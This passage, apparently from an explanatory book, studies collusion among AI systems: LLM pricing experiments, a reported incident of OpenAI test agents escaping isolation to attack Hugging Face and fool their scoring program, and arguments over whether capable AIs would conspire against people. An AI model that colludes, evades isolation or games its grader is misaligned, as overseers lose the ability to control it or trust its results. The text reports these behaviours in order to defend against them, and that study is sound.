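A chooser might expect systems from different developers to have more trouble colluding, since each would know less about how the other responds. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with small models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four firms, each run by a model, set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and some had one of each. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times.

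When each of the four models competed against copies of itself, Claude markets earned 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition, Gemini markets 72 percent and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. GPT markets earned none of it because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that too many customers stopped buying.

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. The effect of mixing depended on which models were included. Gemini started with the highest prices and made markets more collusive than expected from its own and its partner's results. Claude started lower and followed its rivals' price cuts, which made markets less collusive. Only markets with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

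The model that raised prices didn't gain the most from doing so. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so the others could charge a few cents less and take some of its customers. Collusion can therefore survive some cheating, so occasional outbidding by one proposer is weak evidence that the proposers are competing.

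Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) with pairs of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but enforcing a ban from outside did. A model's own assurances are no more reliable than instructions not to collude. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, and the answer was no.

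These experiments test whether models hold back when it is profitable, not whether they favour one another as fellow AI systems. The agents in Lee's experiment and in Fish and colleagues' had no information that their competitors were AI systems. Other studies offer a few hints of favouritism. Mazeika and colleagues found that models moderately favoured the spread of AI systems like themselves, and Lee cites a 2025 study in which language models preferred to form links with similar models. But a preference for similar models could lead a system to favour its own developer's models over a competitor's, which would make collusion between different developers' models harder.

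### Agents of one developer

Agents that can communicate may help one another with far more than keeping prices high. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked together. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning.

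OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a general way to fool the program that would score their work. They aimed to learn more about this program from Hugging Face's systems.

The agents shared discoveries freely. METR found only a few explicit trades and noticed no free-riding, in which an agent uses the others' work but contributes nothing useful. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent that had volunteered for such an experiment tried to delay it, but seems to have decided to go ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

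However, most agents joined for their own reasons. METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system tagged 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and only 21 as wanting to help the others. One agent gave up an experiment it had designed because the risk to its own task was too high.

This is striking evidence of cooperation, but we can infer little from it about proposers from rival developers. The agents ran on a few models from one developer and could understand very brief messages from each other, which METR suggests may be because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. More importantly, they weren't competing. A way to fool the scoring program would have helped all of them, and no agent lost anything when another succeeded. In the repeated game's terms, V was large and R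 was zero. Many that took the biggest risks also believed, wrongly, that they had already ruined their own chances.

A chooser who relies on keeping rival AI proposers apart needs to check that they are, because OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated and were not.

### Whether a conspiracy would hold together

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can safely use even extremely capable AI systems to work on problems such as AI safety, because people can prevent the systems from colluding. Successful collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in their knowledge, capabilities and roles. His argument is about systems that answer questions and don't pursue goals of their own. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and examines what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system.

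Suppose engineers ask twenty AI systems whether a reactor design has a flaw, which stays hidden only if all twenty keep quiet. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the flaw would stay hidden only 12 percent of the time. A system that wanted to organise a conspiracy would also have to approach the others, any of which might report it.

But if the twenty systems are copies that always make the same decision, they keep the secret 90 percent of the time. The argument therefore depends on real differences between the systems. Evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes weakens it. The engineers must also be able to recognise the one honest answer.

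Critics think that very capable systems would get round any such arrangement. If twenty systems are far more intelligent than the people who set them against each other, and would all do better by cooperating, it would be rash to assume that they won't. They could cooperate even if their aims differed. Unless one system's gain is always another's loss, there will be some deal that they all prefer to competition, such as dividing among themselves resources that people would otherwise control.

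The systems might not need to communicate to reach this deal. Each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People would be left out because they can't predict the systems well enough to be reliable partners. The critics add that if people could predict them that well, they wouldn't need several systems, because they could build one they knew was trustworthy.

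Two AI systems with different aims might cooperate against people now and fight over the gains later. The weaker system could foresee this and make a deal with people instead. That deal works only if people have something to offer and can keep their side of it.

Drexler also answers that less capable systems could do much useful work first, such as designing defences and testing them against simulated attacks, so that more capable systems would find less to exploit. Critics doubt there would be enough time, since somebody might build the more capable systems within months. They also worry that systems whose job is to catch each other lying would become very good at reasoning about deception.

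Some people accept part of both arguments. They think careful design could prevent collusion among many different systems, but that two extremely capable systems in an open-ended contest such as a debate would probably collude. Debaters that care only about winning gain nothing by colluding, because one wins only if the other loses. They could gain only if they also cared about something outside the debate, such as what happens after the judge accepts an answer.

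The price experiments partly support both sides. Models from different developers collude without communicating, so variety alone doesn't prevent collusion. But GPT-5.2 captured less of the monopoly profit than GPT-4 had with similar instructions two years earlier, so this form of collusion hasn't simply grown with capability. The disagreement is mostly about systems more capable than any in these experiments and stakes much larger than a simulated firm's profits.

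### Making collusion harder

The repeated game suggests several changes that a chooser could make. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which collusion can last, when the pie or the prize is worth 1 and any shared preference is worth 4:

| Rules of the contest | Proposers who want only a share of the pie | Proposers who also share a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two proposers, who see at once if a rival outbids them | 0.50 | 0.11 |
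| Ten proposers instead of two | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Two proposers, who take four rounds to notice | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Two proposers, with a reward of 4 for the first to break ranks | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| All three changes together | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The three changes work well against collusion among proposers who want only a share of what is being divided, but even together they fail when proposers have a shared preference and value the next contest 80 percent as much as the current one.

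**Sealed offers.** Proposers can punish a rival only if they know he outbid them. If the chooser keeps the drafts secret and announces only the winner, a losing proposer can't tell whether he was outbid or lost a tie-breaking coin toss. Even four losses in a row would happen by chance 1 time in 16. In the auction that Fish and colleagues ran, each bidder learned afterwards the bid it would have needed to win, which made undercutting easy to detect. A public body may be unable to keep the winning draft secret, but it can often delay publishing the others.

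One-off dealings discourage collusion, because a proposer who will never meet his rivals again has nothing to lose by outbidding them. When contests must repeat, making them larger and less frequent also discourages collusion. A weekly discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a yearly one of only 0.59, which is too low for three proposers to collude over a pie, though still easily high enough for proposers with a strong shared preference to collude.

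A chooser can also erase AI systems' memory between contests, so that they can't punish a rival for outbidding them. This may make the systems worse at their work. When Fish and colleagues erased GPT-4's notes after every round, it found the best price for a monopolist in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it kept them. Erasing memory also doesn't stop collusion between systems that hold back because they reason alike, so a chooser who fears this needs proposers who reason differently.

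**New entrants.** A newcomer has no history of restraint with the existing proposers and may outbid them. Once established, it may profit more by colluding with them. Lee's results suggest that a newcomer's behavior matters more than who developed it, since adding Gemini tended to raise prices and adding Claude tended to lower them. A chooser can test a new system against the current ones before relying on it to compete.

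**Rewards for defecting.** Competition authorities often let the first member of a cartel to confess escape its fine, so that each member fears another will confess first. A chooser could also pay a bonus for a draft that is much better than the others. But colluding proposers could exploit this by taking turns to write a slightly better draft while the rest submit terrible ones. She should therefore measure improvement against the fallback or an outsider's draft, rather than the rival drafts.
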